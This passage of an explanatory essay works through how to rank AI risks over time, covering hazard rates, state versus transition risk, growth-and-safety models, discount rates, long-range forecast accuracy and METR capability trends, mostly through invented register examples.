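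Over unlimited time, these two events are therefore equally likely, although one is ten times as likely as the other in any given year. An event with a one-in-a-billion yearly chance would be just as likely. If yearly rates are constant, asking which AI risks will happen "eventually" doesn't rank them. Ranking them requires choosing a finite time horizon or using another quantity, such as the average wait, which is about 100 years for the first event and 1,000 for the second.

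The same arithmetic limits how high a long-standing risk per century can have been. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed for AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), argues that the natural risk of human extinction can't be as high as 1% per century, because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries. At 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 540 million. Ord estimates the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. This argument doesn't work for advanced AI, because humanity has no long record of surviving it.

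A catastrophe can be avoided forever only if its hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough to keep the total area under the hazard curve finite. Suppose the rate starts at 0.01 per year and declines continuously by 2% a year. The area is then 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, and the probability that the catastrophe ever happens is 39%. A rate of 0.01/(1 + t), with t in years, also falls to zero, but more slowly. Its area up to year t is 0.01 × ln(1 + t), which grows without limit, so the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. But the chance that it happens within a million years is only 13%, so a planner can reasonably ignore that kind of certainty.

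### Harms that recur and catastrophes that happen once

If a harm can recur, like risk B in the invented register, its cumulative hazard is the average number of times it occurs, provided one occurrence doesn't change the rate of the next. For example, two events might each have a rate of 0.01 per year and kill a million people each time, but only one of them can recur. Over a century, the recurring event kills a million people on average and the once-only event about 630,000. Over a thousand years, the averages are ten million and one million. The recurring total keeps growing as the horizon lengthens, while the once-only total can't exceed one million. Over a very long horizon, ordinary, repeated harms can therefore rank above a single disaster, unless the disaster's magnitude includes the future lives it prevents.

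Extinction also stops every other harm from accumulating. Suppose humanity faces a constant extinction rate of 0.01 per year. Risk X kills 100 people a year for the next ten years, and risk Y kills 110 people a year from year 20 to year 30. If we ignore extinction, X kills 1,000 people and Y kills 1,100, so Y ranks first. Weighting each year's deaths by the chance that humanity survives until then gives about 952 for X and 857 for Y, which puts X first. Y's total falls more because its deaths come later, when humanity is less likely to still exist.

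Two catastrophes that would each end everything compete with one another in the same way. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01 per year, their separate probabilities over a century are 86% and 63%. These total about 150%, so an assessor can't add them, but can add the hazard rates. The combined rate of 0.03 gives a 95% chance that one of the two happens within the century. That 95% splits in proportion to the rates, into a 63% chance that the more likely catastrophe comes first and a 32% chance that the other does. Over unlimited time the split is 67% to 33%, so an assessor can still rank the two by which is more likely to come first, even though their separate probabilities would both reach 100%.

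The probability of a catastrophe that can happen only once is also hard to measure. Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, says that measuring a 1% probability might take a thousand trials, with about ten occurrences. Humanity would not survive the first occurrence of an existential catastrophe, so nobody can run such trials, and assessors are usually unsure of the rate.

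### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose an assessor thinks a catastrophe that can happen only once has either a 2% chance each year or no chance at all, and considers the two equally likely. The chance that it happens this year is 1%, the same as for a catastrophe with a known 1% yearly chance. Over a century, the uncertain catastrophe has a 43% chance of happening, which is the average of 87% (1 − 0.98^100) and zero, while the one with the known 1% yearly chance has a 63% chance.

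The uncertain case comes out lower because the event can happen only once, so doubling the yearly chance less than doubles the total risk. Raising the yearly chance from 1% to 2% increases the risk over a century from 63% to 87%, while cutting it to zero removes all 63 percentage points. Over unlimited time the gap is wider, with a total of 50% for the uncertain risk and 100% for the known one.

This holds only if the unknown rate stays the same every year. If a fresh coin toss decided each year whether that year's chance was 2% or zero, every year would carry a 1% chance, and the chance over the century would again be 63%. When the rate stays the same, each year of survival is evidence that it is zero. After a century without the catastrophe, the assessor's probability that the rate is 2% would have dropped from 50% to 12%, and the estimated yearly chance from 1% to 0.23%.

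Not knowing a risk's rate can change its ranking. A risk with a known 0.8% yearly chance ranks below the uncertain one this year (0.8% against 1%) but above it over a century (55% against 43%). In the invented register, where every rate was known, the ranking changed because a rate changed over time, but here both underlying rates are constant. For harms that recur, the uncertainty doesn't change the expected total, because a known 1% rate and an uncertain rate that averages 1% both produce an average of one event per century.

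The effect is large when experts disagree, as they do about AI. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of some catastrophe at zero and the tenth puts it at 10%. An official who averages the yearly figures gets 1%, which becomes 63% over a century. If the official instead converts each expert's figure to a century-long risk before averaging, the result is 10%. If the official thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the second method is correct and the first overstates the risk by a factor of six.

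### State risk and transition risk

A yearly rate is the wrong starting point for some dangers. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state risks and transition, or step, risks. A state risk builds up the longer one stays in a given condition, while a transition risk comes from moving to a new one. An asteroid strike is a state risk, since the Earth is more likely to be hit by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. Fitch takes the same distinction from Ord's book *The Precipice* and describes state risks as ones to deal with as fast as possible and transition risks as ones to manage sustainably.

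Suppose that building the first AI system far more capable than people carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, no matter when it happens. If the system is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% in each of those years. If its arrival is spread evenly over 100 years, the yearly chance is 0.1%. A register of yearly chances would show the risk as five times as large in the first case, although the two cases differ only in when the system is forecast to arrive. Treating the 0.5% as a constant yearly rate for a century would give a total of 39%, almost four times the true figure.

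The distinction also affects what delay achieves. In the invented register, risk C is a state risk, because the capable system has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year it exists. Postponing the system from year ten to year twenty lowers C's thirty-year probability from 9.5% to 4.9%. If C were a transition risk, with a single 9.5% chance of catastrophe when the system was switched on, the same delay would not lower the thirty-year probability unless people used the extra time to make the system safer. A register can describe a transition risk better with two numbers, the chance of catastrophe if the transition happens and a forecast of when it will happen.

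*State vs. step risk* suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that once someone builds a superintelligent system, either a catastrophe follows or the system is safe and can protect humanity from other dangers, so the total risk stops rising either way. To assess whether delay is worthwhile, the paper guesses that a system built in 2022 would carry a 50% chance of catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would remove about one percentage point. A year's delay would also add about 0.0001% of natural risk and 0.001% of nuclear risk. These numbers strongly favor delay, but the paper adds that other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, pose the more serious risk during a delay. Bostrom likewise judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the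 transition risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of part of his book.

The danger from AI may not end when the transition does. The world went through the transition to nuclear weapons in 1945 and has lived with a state risk from them ever since. Gan allows for both kinds of risk in AI. A model already in use can act against its developers' intentions for as long as they keep it running, which is state risk, and training a stronger model with unknown properties adds transition risk.

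### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

Whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely depends on which of these risks the world faces. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider state risk alone. They assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. For example, a world that can engineer viruses but has no good vaccines has a different hazard rate from one with better vaccines. They also assume that technology rises without limit and passes through every level exactly once.

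Because of that last assumption, they can add up the hazard over technology levels instead of years. A small rise dA takes a time of dA divided by the speed of progress, dA/dt. Substituting this for dt gives

H = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The risk from each level of technology is its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends at that level. Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk from each, whatever its hazard rate.

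An invented example shows how this can be true even when today's risk rises. A world spends 50 years at a hazard rate of 0.001 per year, then 50 years at 0.01 per year, and then becomes perfectly safe. If technology advances twice as fast from the start, each period lasts 25 years.

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate in year 30 | 0.001 per year | 0.01 per year |
| Probability over 25 years | 2.5% | 2.5% |
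| Probability over 50 years | 4.9% | 24% |
| Probability over all time | 42% | 24% |

From year 25 to year 50, the current risk level is ten times as high in the faster world. Someone who looks 50 years ahead will also prefer the slower world. Only the sum over all time favors acceleration, because by year 50 the slower world has yet to go through most of its dangerous period. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down.

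The argument requires the total area under the hazard curve to be finite. If the area is infinite, a temporary acceleration removes only a finite part of it, and the probability of catastrophe stays at 100%. A permanent acceleration may make the area finite, which would bring the probability below 100%. Stopping technological progress permanently keeps the hazard rate at its current level, and if that level is above zero, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same reasoning to a world sent back to 1924. Its hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

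The paper's argument for a finite area is economic. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for safety. The hazard rate can then rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. Whether it falls fast enough depends on a parameter, γ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. The simulation uses 1.5, and the paper cites economic evidence for values above 1.

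Acceleration helps only a little in that simulation. The hazard rate today is 0.1% a year and grows by 2% a year, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology skips an area of 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011, under the hazard curve and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

### Where speed raises the total or makes no difference

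Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, where x stands for safety policies and tools that improve with time, however fast other technology advances. Let x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k, so that k sets the speed of technology. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k − 2). If k is 0.5, the total area under the hazard curve is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 14%. If k is 1.5, the area is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The hazard rate falls toward zero in both cases, but in the second it falls too slowly to keep the area finite.

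The result in their simple model therefore applies only if everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up, including safety measures. Some safety measures might well keep up with AI, such as software that AI systems can test and repair. But treaties, court rulings and the training of inspectors would probably not happen twice as fast just because AI developed twice as fast.

Transition risk changes the result again. Here the hazard rate depends on the speed of progress as well as the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make it proportional to the speed raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ and halves the time, so it multiplies the total area by 2^(ζ − 1), if safety policy stays the same:

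| ζ | Effect on cumulative hazard of doubling the speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | No change |
| 2 | Doubles |

The middle case describes a fixed series of dangerous experiments, each with the same chance of disaster whether or not others are under way. Running them sooner changes the date of a disaster but not its probability. The economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model of technology works this way. Stopping altogether still lowers the risk, because it avoids the remaining experiments. Values above 1 would fit AI if developing several new models at once made each of them more dangerous, for example because the same safety team had to check them all.

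In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine state risk and transition risk and conclude that the growth rate that minimizes the total is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage of the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, they explain that the safest growth rate is finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, and that any state risk keeps this rate above zero.

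Models with different assumptions can give the opposite answer. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a program that speeds up science by a year adds a year to the time humanity spends in a dangerous period, because it brings forward the beginning of that period but not its end. To reduce the overall risk of extinction, the program would also have to cut the yearly risk by about 2%. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster science brings forward the end of the period too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world in which advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption. Faster growth then raises the hazard rate, and no safer period follows.

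### The pace of AI development

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns technology as a whole, not AI in particular. *Strategy* comes close to reading it as a case for faster AI when it argues that companies and countries reduce risk by outrunning it. But a company that speeds up AI faster than the defenses against it is closer to the counterexample. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also write that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing stricter regulation sooner. They assume that this regulation will be close to optimal, which is hard to take for granted with AI. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* also points out that humanity may face fairly low risk now and a very high peak later. Spending more on safety at the same rate of growth might lower that peak, and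 the commenter thinks this is mostly what people worried about existential risk are trying to do.

Gan applies the same change of variables to AI capability and finds that cumulative hazard has two parts. State risk is the hazard at each level of capability times the time spent there, so it grows when development slows. Transition risk is the same at any speed. Slowing down therefore raises the total unless something makes AI safer in the meantime, so people who want to slow AI down need to show that something will. In Gan's model, safety research does this by reducing the hazard from every later system.

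The numbers in Gan's main scenario come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. About three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months. In surveys, AI researchers have given much lower median estimates for such an outcome, of 5 to 10%.

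A pause at the start of the 18 months adds little risk in this scenario, because the first system carries a state hazard of only 0.00235 per month. Waiting twelve months adds at most 0.028 to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, so the pause lowers the total if a year of safety research removes more than about 2% of the later danger. That break-even point would be the same if the overall risk were 10% instead of 75%, because Gan's method scales the added and cumulative hazards down together. Just before the end, state hazard has reached about 0.60 per month, so pausing for a single month with no progress on safety would raise the total probability from 75% to 86%. New safety research would then have little danger left to reduce, since Gan counts danger only up to the final milestone.

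Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan assumes 8.3%, chosen so that a twelve-month pause reproduces another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict oversight. The case for an early pause still holds if the figure is much lower. But if research had no effect, the twelve-month pause would raise the probability of catastrophe slightly, to just under 76%.

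Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator who learns about a technology both by letting a company scale it up and by letting time pass. The scaling can't be undone, and the company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how fast the technology may scale and adjusting that limit as new information arrives. This result still holds if waiting also gives researchers and lawmakers time to make a harmful technology safe.

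## How far ahead should the sum run, and how much should later harm count?

The survival formula works for any period, so an assessor still has to decide where to stop and whether a death a century from now should count as much as one this year. People give three reasons for counting later harm less: it may never arise because something else ends the future first, it is harder to predict, and some people think harm matters less simply because it is later, which economists call pure time preference. Assessors often use a single discount rate for all three, although each calls for a different correction.

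A discount rate of r per year multiplies harm that is t years away by 1/(1 + r)^t. Small differences in r become large ones over a century:

| Yearly discount rate | Weight after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1.4% | 87% | 66% | 25% |
| 3% | 74% | 41% | 5% |
| 6% | 56% | 17% | 0.3% |

At 3%, 100 deaths a century from now count as about five deaths today. At 0.1%, they count as about 90.

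Economists usually calculate the discount rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, r = δ + ηg. δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, like γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The formula includes ηg because richer people suffer less from losing a given sum of money. Wealth doesn't make dying any less bad, so a register that counts deaths should leave ηg out. An assessor who applies a 3% rate from a guide to cost-benefit analysis to deaths is probably discounting them for income growth without meaning to.

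### The chance that nobody is there to be harmed

The best-known use of a very low rate is in the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern held that every generation counts equally, and set δ at 0.1% a year only to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct. With growth of 1.3% a year and η at 1, his full discount rate for money was 1.4% a year.

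This is the same weighting by humanity's chance of survival that reversed the order of risks X and Y. Even someone who thinks the timing of a harm makes no moral difference should apply it.

A constant rate of 0.1% a year fits AI badly, though, because the danger may be concentrated in a short period. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction in the next 20 years and a 0.01% chance each year after that. Harm should then be weighted at 90% in year 20, 89% in year 100 and 82% in year 1,000. A constant 0.1% rate gives 98%, 90% and 37%. The two happen to be close in year 100, but by year 1,000 the constant rate gives harm less than half the weight it should have.

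An assessor who ranks an extinction risk from AI also has to leave that risk out of the discount rate. The survival formula already allows for the chance that the catastrophe happened earlier, so discounting for it would count it twice.

### The argument over pure time preference

Most moral philosophers think δ should be zero once the chance of extinction is counted separately. The philosopher Derek Parfit made an early case for this in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (Parfit, 1981), which came out of work on energy policy, where the benefits of a decision can arrive long after its costs. People who defend a discount rate usually care about something that tends to go with delay, such as uncertainty or rising incomes. Parfit advises counting those things directly, because they don't change by the same percentage every year. The date itself then seems to matter no more than distance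 does, and nobody proposes to count a death for 3% less with every mile between the victim and the person responsible.

In a 1992 essay, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen imagined a person of 21 who learns they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Discounting later harm makes such a trade look reasonable. At a discount rate of only 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh more than 700 million deaths today.

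The economists who answered Stern mostly argued from how much people now would have to give up under a near-zero rate. William Nordhaus, who preferred a δ of 1.5%, supposed that climate change would reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onward, forever. With Stern's values, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1, people in 2007 should have been willing to give up 56% of a year's consumption to prevent this. When η is 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so each year's loss lowers welfare by about 0.001 units. Discounted and summed from 193 years ahead, these losses total 0.001 × e^(−0.193)/0.001, or 0.82 units, the same loss as giving up 56% of one year's consumption. Raising δ alone to 1.5% reduces the answer to about 0.4%.

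Partha Dasgupta made a similar complaint about saving. In a simple economy where investments return 4% a year, Stern's values imply that people should save 97.5% of their income. Dasgupta blamed η rather than δ. Raising η to 3 cuts the savings rate to about a third while still counting future people equally. Martin Weitzman suggested 2% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for growth, for a discount rate of 6%. He thought Stern might be right for the wrong reason, because the strongest case for acting on climate change was the small chance of a disaster.

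Weitzman also showed that uncertainty about the discount rate increases the weight of distant harm. If 1% and 5% are equally likely to be correct, the weight of harm a century from now is the average of the weights at those two rates, 37% and 0.8%, or 19%. A constant rate of 1.7% would give the same weight, while the average rate of 3% would give only 5%. Over longer periods, the equivalent constant rate falls toward 1%.

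Another defense of time preference appeals to loyalty. Many people think they may favor their own children over strangers, so perhaps a generation may favor itself and its near descendants. Parfit objected that special ties may excuse failing to help a stranger but not inflicting grave harm on one. He also objected that ties can't keep weakening by the same percentage forever, so the discount rate would have to fall over time. Mogensen answers both objections in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* and concludes that neither rules out this kind of discounting.

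Even if Mogensen is right, the argument is of limited use for ranking AI risks. It concerns how much one group of people may favor another, and a public register normally counts a stranger's death the same as anyone else's. The arguments from saving don't transfer easily either, since they concern how much consumption people should give up for richer descendants. For deaths from AI, a δ close to the chance of extinction from other causes seems most defensible.

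### How forecasts fare at a distance

Poor predictability is a different problem, because a distant forecast can be too low as well as too high. An assessor who distrusts a forecast should move it toward the rate at which similar events have happened before. Suppose that rate is 0.1% a year and the assessor gives the forecast a fifth of the weight. A forecast of 0.5% then falls to 0.18%, but one of 0.01% rises to 0.082%. Distrust therefore brings the estimates for distant risks closer together, which makes those risks harder to rank but doesn't make all of them smaller. An assessor can't make this adjustment for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is no past rate to use.

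Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment to measure how accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead would take at least ten years to produce results. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, looked instead for studies of old forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy adds that even a precise one can become impossible to check if nobody reliably measures the relevant quantity any more.

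One of the few direct tests is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance of changes within 5, 10 and 25 years, such as a country declaring that it had nuclear weapons. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise did not help even at short range.

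Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so the results probably overstate how well long-range forecasting would work for AI. They also list serious weaknesses, including small samples and rushed answers. The experts' advantage also depends on a few near misses. It would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

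The study also describes how people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up, which directly affects the choice of horizon. A forecaster might put a risk at 50% over five years, 60% over ten and 60% again over 25. At a constant rate, 50% over five years implies 75% over ten and 97% over 25. An expert's thirty-year estimate may therefore be just a five-year estimate with a little added, and people compiling a register that asks for both should check whether they are consistent.

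For AI, the best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts in AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. The largest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

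The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. An assessor therefore can't assume that every technology will arrive sooner than forecasters think.

These answers came within about three years, so they can't show how accuracy declines over decades, but they show that forecasts about AI can be badly wrong in well under five years. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but still didn't beat the trend rule.

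The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so trusting whoever did best at short range does little to settle disagreements about the long range. The next large batch of forecasts can be checked in 2030.

### How quickly a present-day score goes out of date

Considering only present risk has a problem too, because measurements of present AI systems soon go out of date. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR calls this a "time horizon", which is unrelated to the horizon of a risk assessment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), METR found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks.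 At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, in a year, and by about a hundred over the two years that British officials use for malicious risks.

The pace of AI progress has surprised researchers who study it. On 14 January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would manage tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards scored about 12 hours, and by 5 March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the prediction was much too conservative. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. That is close to the January prediction, but METR had changed the tasks in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

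The trend in task length is more certain than any single measurement. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, which it isn't. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a doubling time of 3.6 months changed by 10%, task lengths would still grow eight- to thirteenfold a year.

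A tenfold rise in the length of tasks AI can complete does not mean a tenfold rise in ability, still less in danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody has a formula for converting task length into a probability of catastrophe.

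Benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with company data on real research tasks. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after Naam's adjustment. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. If AI improved as fast at real work as on the benchmark, it would make up a 33-fold gap in about 18 months, but Naam argues that it is improving much more slowly.

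AI is still improving fast enough to affect the scores in a risk register. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. An official who scored AI's contribution to cyber attacks in March would have been assessing a rather different technology from the one that existed in October.

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who fear a takeover by AI have also moved their forecasts of the most extreme risks, from perhaps a decade away to within a few years. Many other people dispute their premises, but the invented register shows how such a revision affects a ranking. Suppose that risk C's yearly chance jumps to 0.5% after three years instead of ten, and stays there. C's five-year probability rises from 0.005% to 1.0%,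 a factor of 200, while its thirty-year probability rises only from 9.5% to 12.7%. A mistake about the date distorts the short-window figure far more, even though people usually consider short windows the safer choice.

### Small doses over long periods

Radiation protection specialists have dealt with sums over long periods for decades. They add up the doses that everyone in a population receives to get a "collective dose". A nuclear plant or waste store can give very small doses to very many people for centuries. A common rule of thumb is that each sievert (the unit of dose) adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer.

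Suppose a facility exposes a population of a billion to one millionth of a sievert per person per year for 1,000 years. The collective dose is a million person-sieverts, and multiplying by 5% gives 50,000 deaths. But each person's dose is less than a thousandth of what they get from natural sources, and at present rates about two billion people in that population would die of cancer over the 1,000 years anyway. The 50,000 also depends on harm staying proportional to dose at levels too low to measure, and on nobody finding a cure for cancer in 1,000 years. Nobody can check either assumption.

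The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP, 2007), which advises regulators, therefore warns against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. It reserves collective dose for comparing ways of protecting people, and recommends stating and limiting the range of doses and the period that the sum covers. In later, slightly milder guidance, the ICRP asks for caution in predicting health effects this way and for comparison with the background rate of disease.

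Critics think the warning lets polluters avoid responsibility. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, objects that the ICRP says it is too uncertain to estimate the cancers, yet is certain enough to recommend a level of exposure below which regulation stops. The objection has some force, because readers may wrongly assume the harm is zero when a report leaves out the sum.

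The nearest equivalent in AI to the radiation sum is a tiny chance of harm per conversation multiplied by trillions of conversations, where a small error in the chance becomes a large error in the total. Risk C's 0.5% yearly chance of 10 million deaths is not a trivial risk. But C has the same weakness as the radiation sum, because 99.9% of its cumulative hazard comes from years 11 to 30, which nobody can check.

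### What each method does to risk C

The simplest method is a fixed cut-off, which counts all harm up to some year in full and ignores the rest. It is easy to explain, but the choice of year can decide the ranking. In the invented register, B comes first with a cut-off of up to ten years, and C comes first with one of eleven to thirty. An assessor could show this by reporting the range of cut-offs over which each risk comes first.

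The jump is so sharp only because the example fixes the date when C becomes dangerous. If the dangerous period were equally likely to start at the end of any year from the first to the twentieth, the ten-year total for C would be about 110,000 deaths. C would lead even over two years, with about 2,700 expected deaths against 2,000 for B, because there would be a one-in-twenty chance that year two is already dangerous. A short window excludes a future danger almost completely only if the assessor is confident that the danger will start after the window ends, and recent forecasts of AI don't justify much confidence.

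A declining weight has no sudden edge. These are the thirty-year totals at several discount rates, counting each year's deaths at the end of the year:

| Yearly discount rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,700 | 30,000 | 950,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,660 | 29,500 | 940,000 |
| 3% | 1,760 | 19,600 | 530,000 |
| 6% | 1,240 | 13,800 | 310,000 |

The order is the same at every discount rate that Stern and the critics proposed. B would overtake C only at a rate of about 49% a year, which nobody defends. For dangers that may arrive within a decade or two, the discount rate therefore matters much less than the choice of cut-off.

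The rate matters more for distant dangers. If C became dangerous after year 100 and the sum ran for 120 years, C would have about 40,000 weighted deaths and B about 32,000 at a 3% rate. At 6%, C would have about 3,300 and B about 16,700, so their order would reverse. With a single rate, a reader who sees C's total drop from 950,000 to 530,000 also can't tell whether the assessor expects humanity to end early, distrusts the forecast or cares less about people who die later.

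Separate reporting keeps each period in its own row:

| Period | A | B | C | Basis for C's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | 180 | 2,000 | 200 | Tests of existing systems |
| Years 3–10 | 720 | 8,000 | 800 | Trends and forecasts |
| Years 11–30 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 950,000 | Judgment about systems nobody has built |

B leads in the first two rows and C in the third. C's large number stays in the register, next to a description of how little supports it, and a critic can dispute that row without disputing the others. The ICRP's advice to state the period of a sum also supports keeping the rows separate.

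The table doesn't rank the three risks in a single order, so a funder with money for only one of them still has to decide how far to trust the last row.

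## When is it enough to rank by probability alone?

An assessor who ranks by probability alone doesn't have to estimate magnitudes. Sometimes multiplying by magnitude wouldn't change the order anyway.

Risk 1 has more expected harm than risk 2 if p₁ × m₁ > p₂ × m₂, where p is a risk's probability and m is its magnitude. Dividing both sides by p₂ × m₁ gives

p₁/p₂ > m₂/m₁

If risk 1 is six times as likely as risk 2, it ranks first both by probability and by probability times magnitude, as long as risk 2 would do less than six times as much harm. The assessor doesn't need to know either magnitude, only that they differ by less than a factor of six.

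That condition often holds within a group of similar harms, such as leaks of customer data from different companies, but rarely across a whole register of AI risks. In a register, the probabilities might range from near certainty to 1 in 10,000, and the magnitudes from one death to eight billion.

### Equal harms, legal limits and unknown magnitudes

In the simplest case, ranking by probability alone is enough because all the harms are equally bad. If ten hospitals of the same size use the same faulty AI system to prioritize emergency patients, engineers can start with the hospital where it is most likely to fail.

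Ranking by probability can also be enough when a rule sets a pass-or-fail limit. Suppose a law bars companies from releasing any AI model with more than a 0.1% yearly chance of causing over 1,000 deaths. A developer finds three ways this could happen, no two of which can occur in the same year, with chances of 0.08%, 0.04% and 0.01%. The total is 0.13%, so the model fails. Eliminating either of the first two would bring it under the limit, but eliminating the third would not, so ranking by probability is right for passing the test. But if the first would kill 2,000 people and the third a million, the developer could comply by eliminating the first, which accounts for 1.6 expected deaths a year, while leaving the third, which accounts for 100.

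Assessors also leave out magnitude when they can't estimate it. If they have no reason to think one harm is larger than another, their average estimate of magnitude is the same for each, and ranking by probability gives the right order. But assessors rarely know this little. Nobody can reliably quantify damage to democracy, but almost everyone would agree that human extinction is worse than leaked passwords.

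Disagreement about magnitude is more common. Suppose a data leak has a 40% chance and a disinformation campaign a 10% chance. One official thinks the campaign would be ten times as bad as the leak, and another thinks the reverse. If they multiply probability by magnitude, the first official puts the campaign first by a factor of 2.5, and the second puts the leak first. Ranking by probability alone gives the same order as the second official's, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

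### Bostrom's rule

The best-known rule that relies on probability alone is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok". Under this rule, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, explains the reasoning behind the rule and argues against it.

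Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. If the future after a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing, the expected value of the future is P × K. If nothing people do now can change K, the best action is the one that makes P highest. Every existential catastrophe then destroys the same amount of value, K, so ranking these catastrophes by probability gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss.

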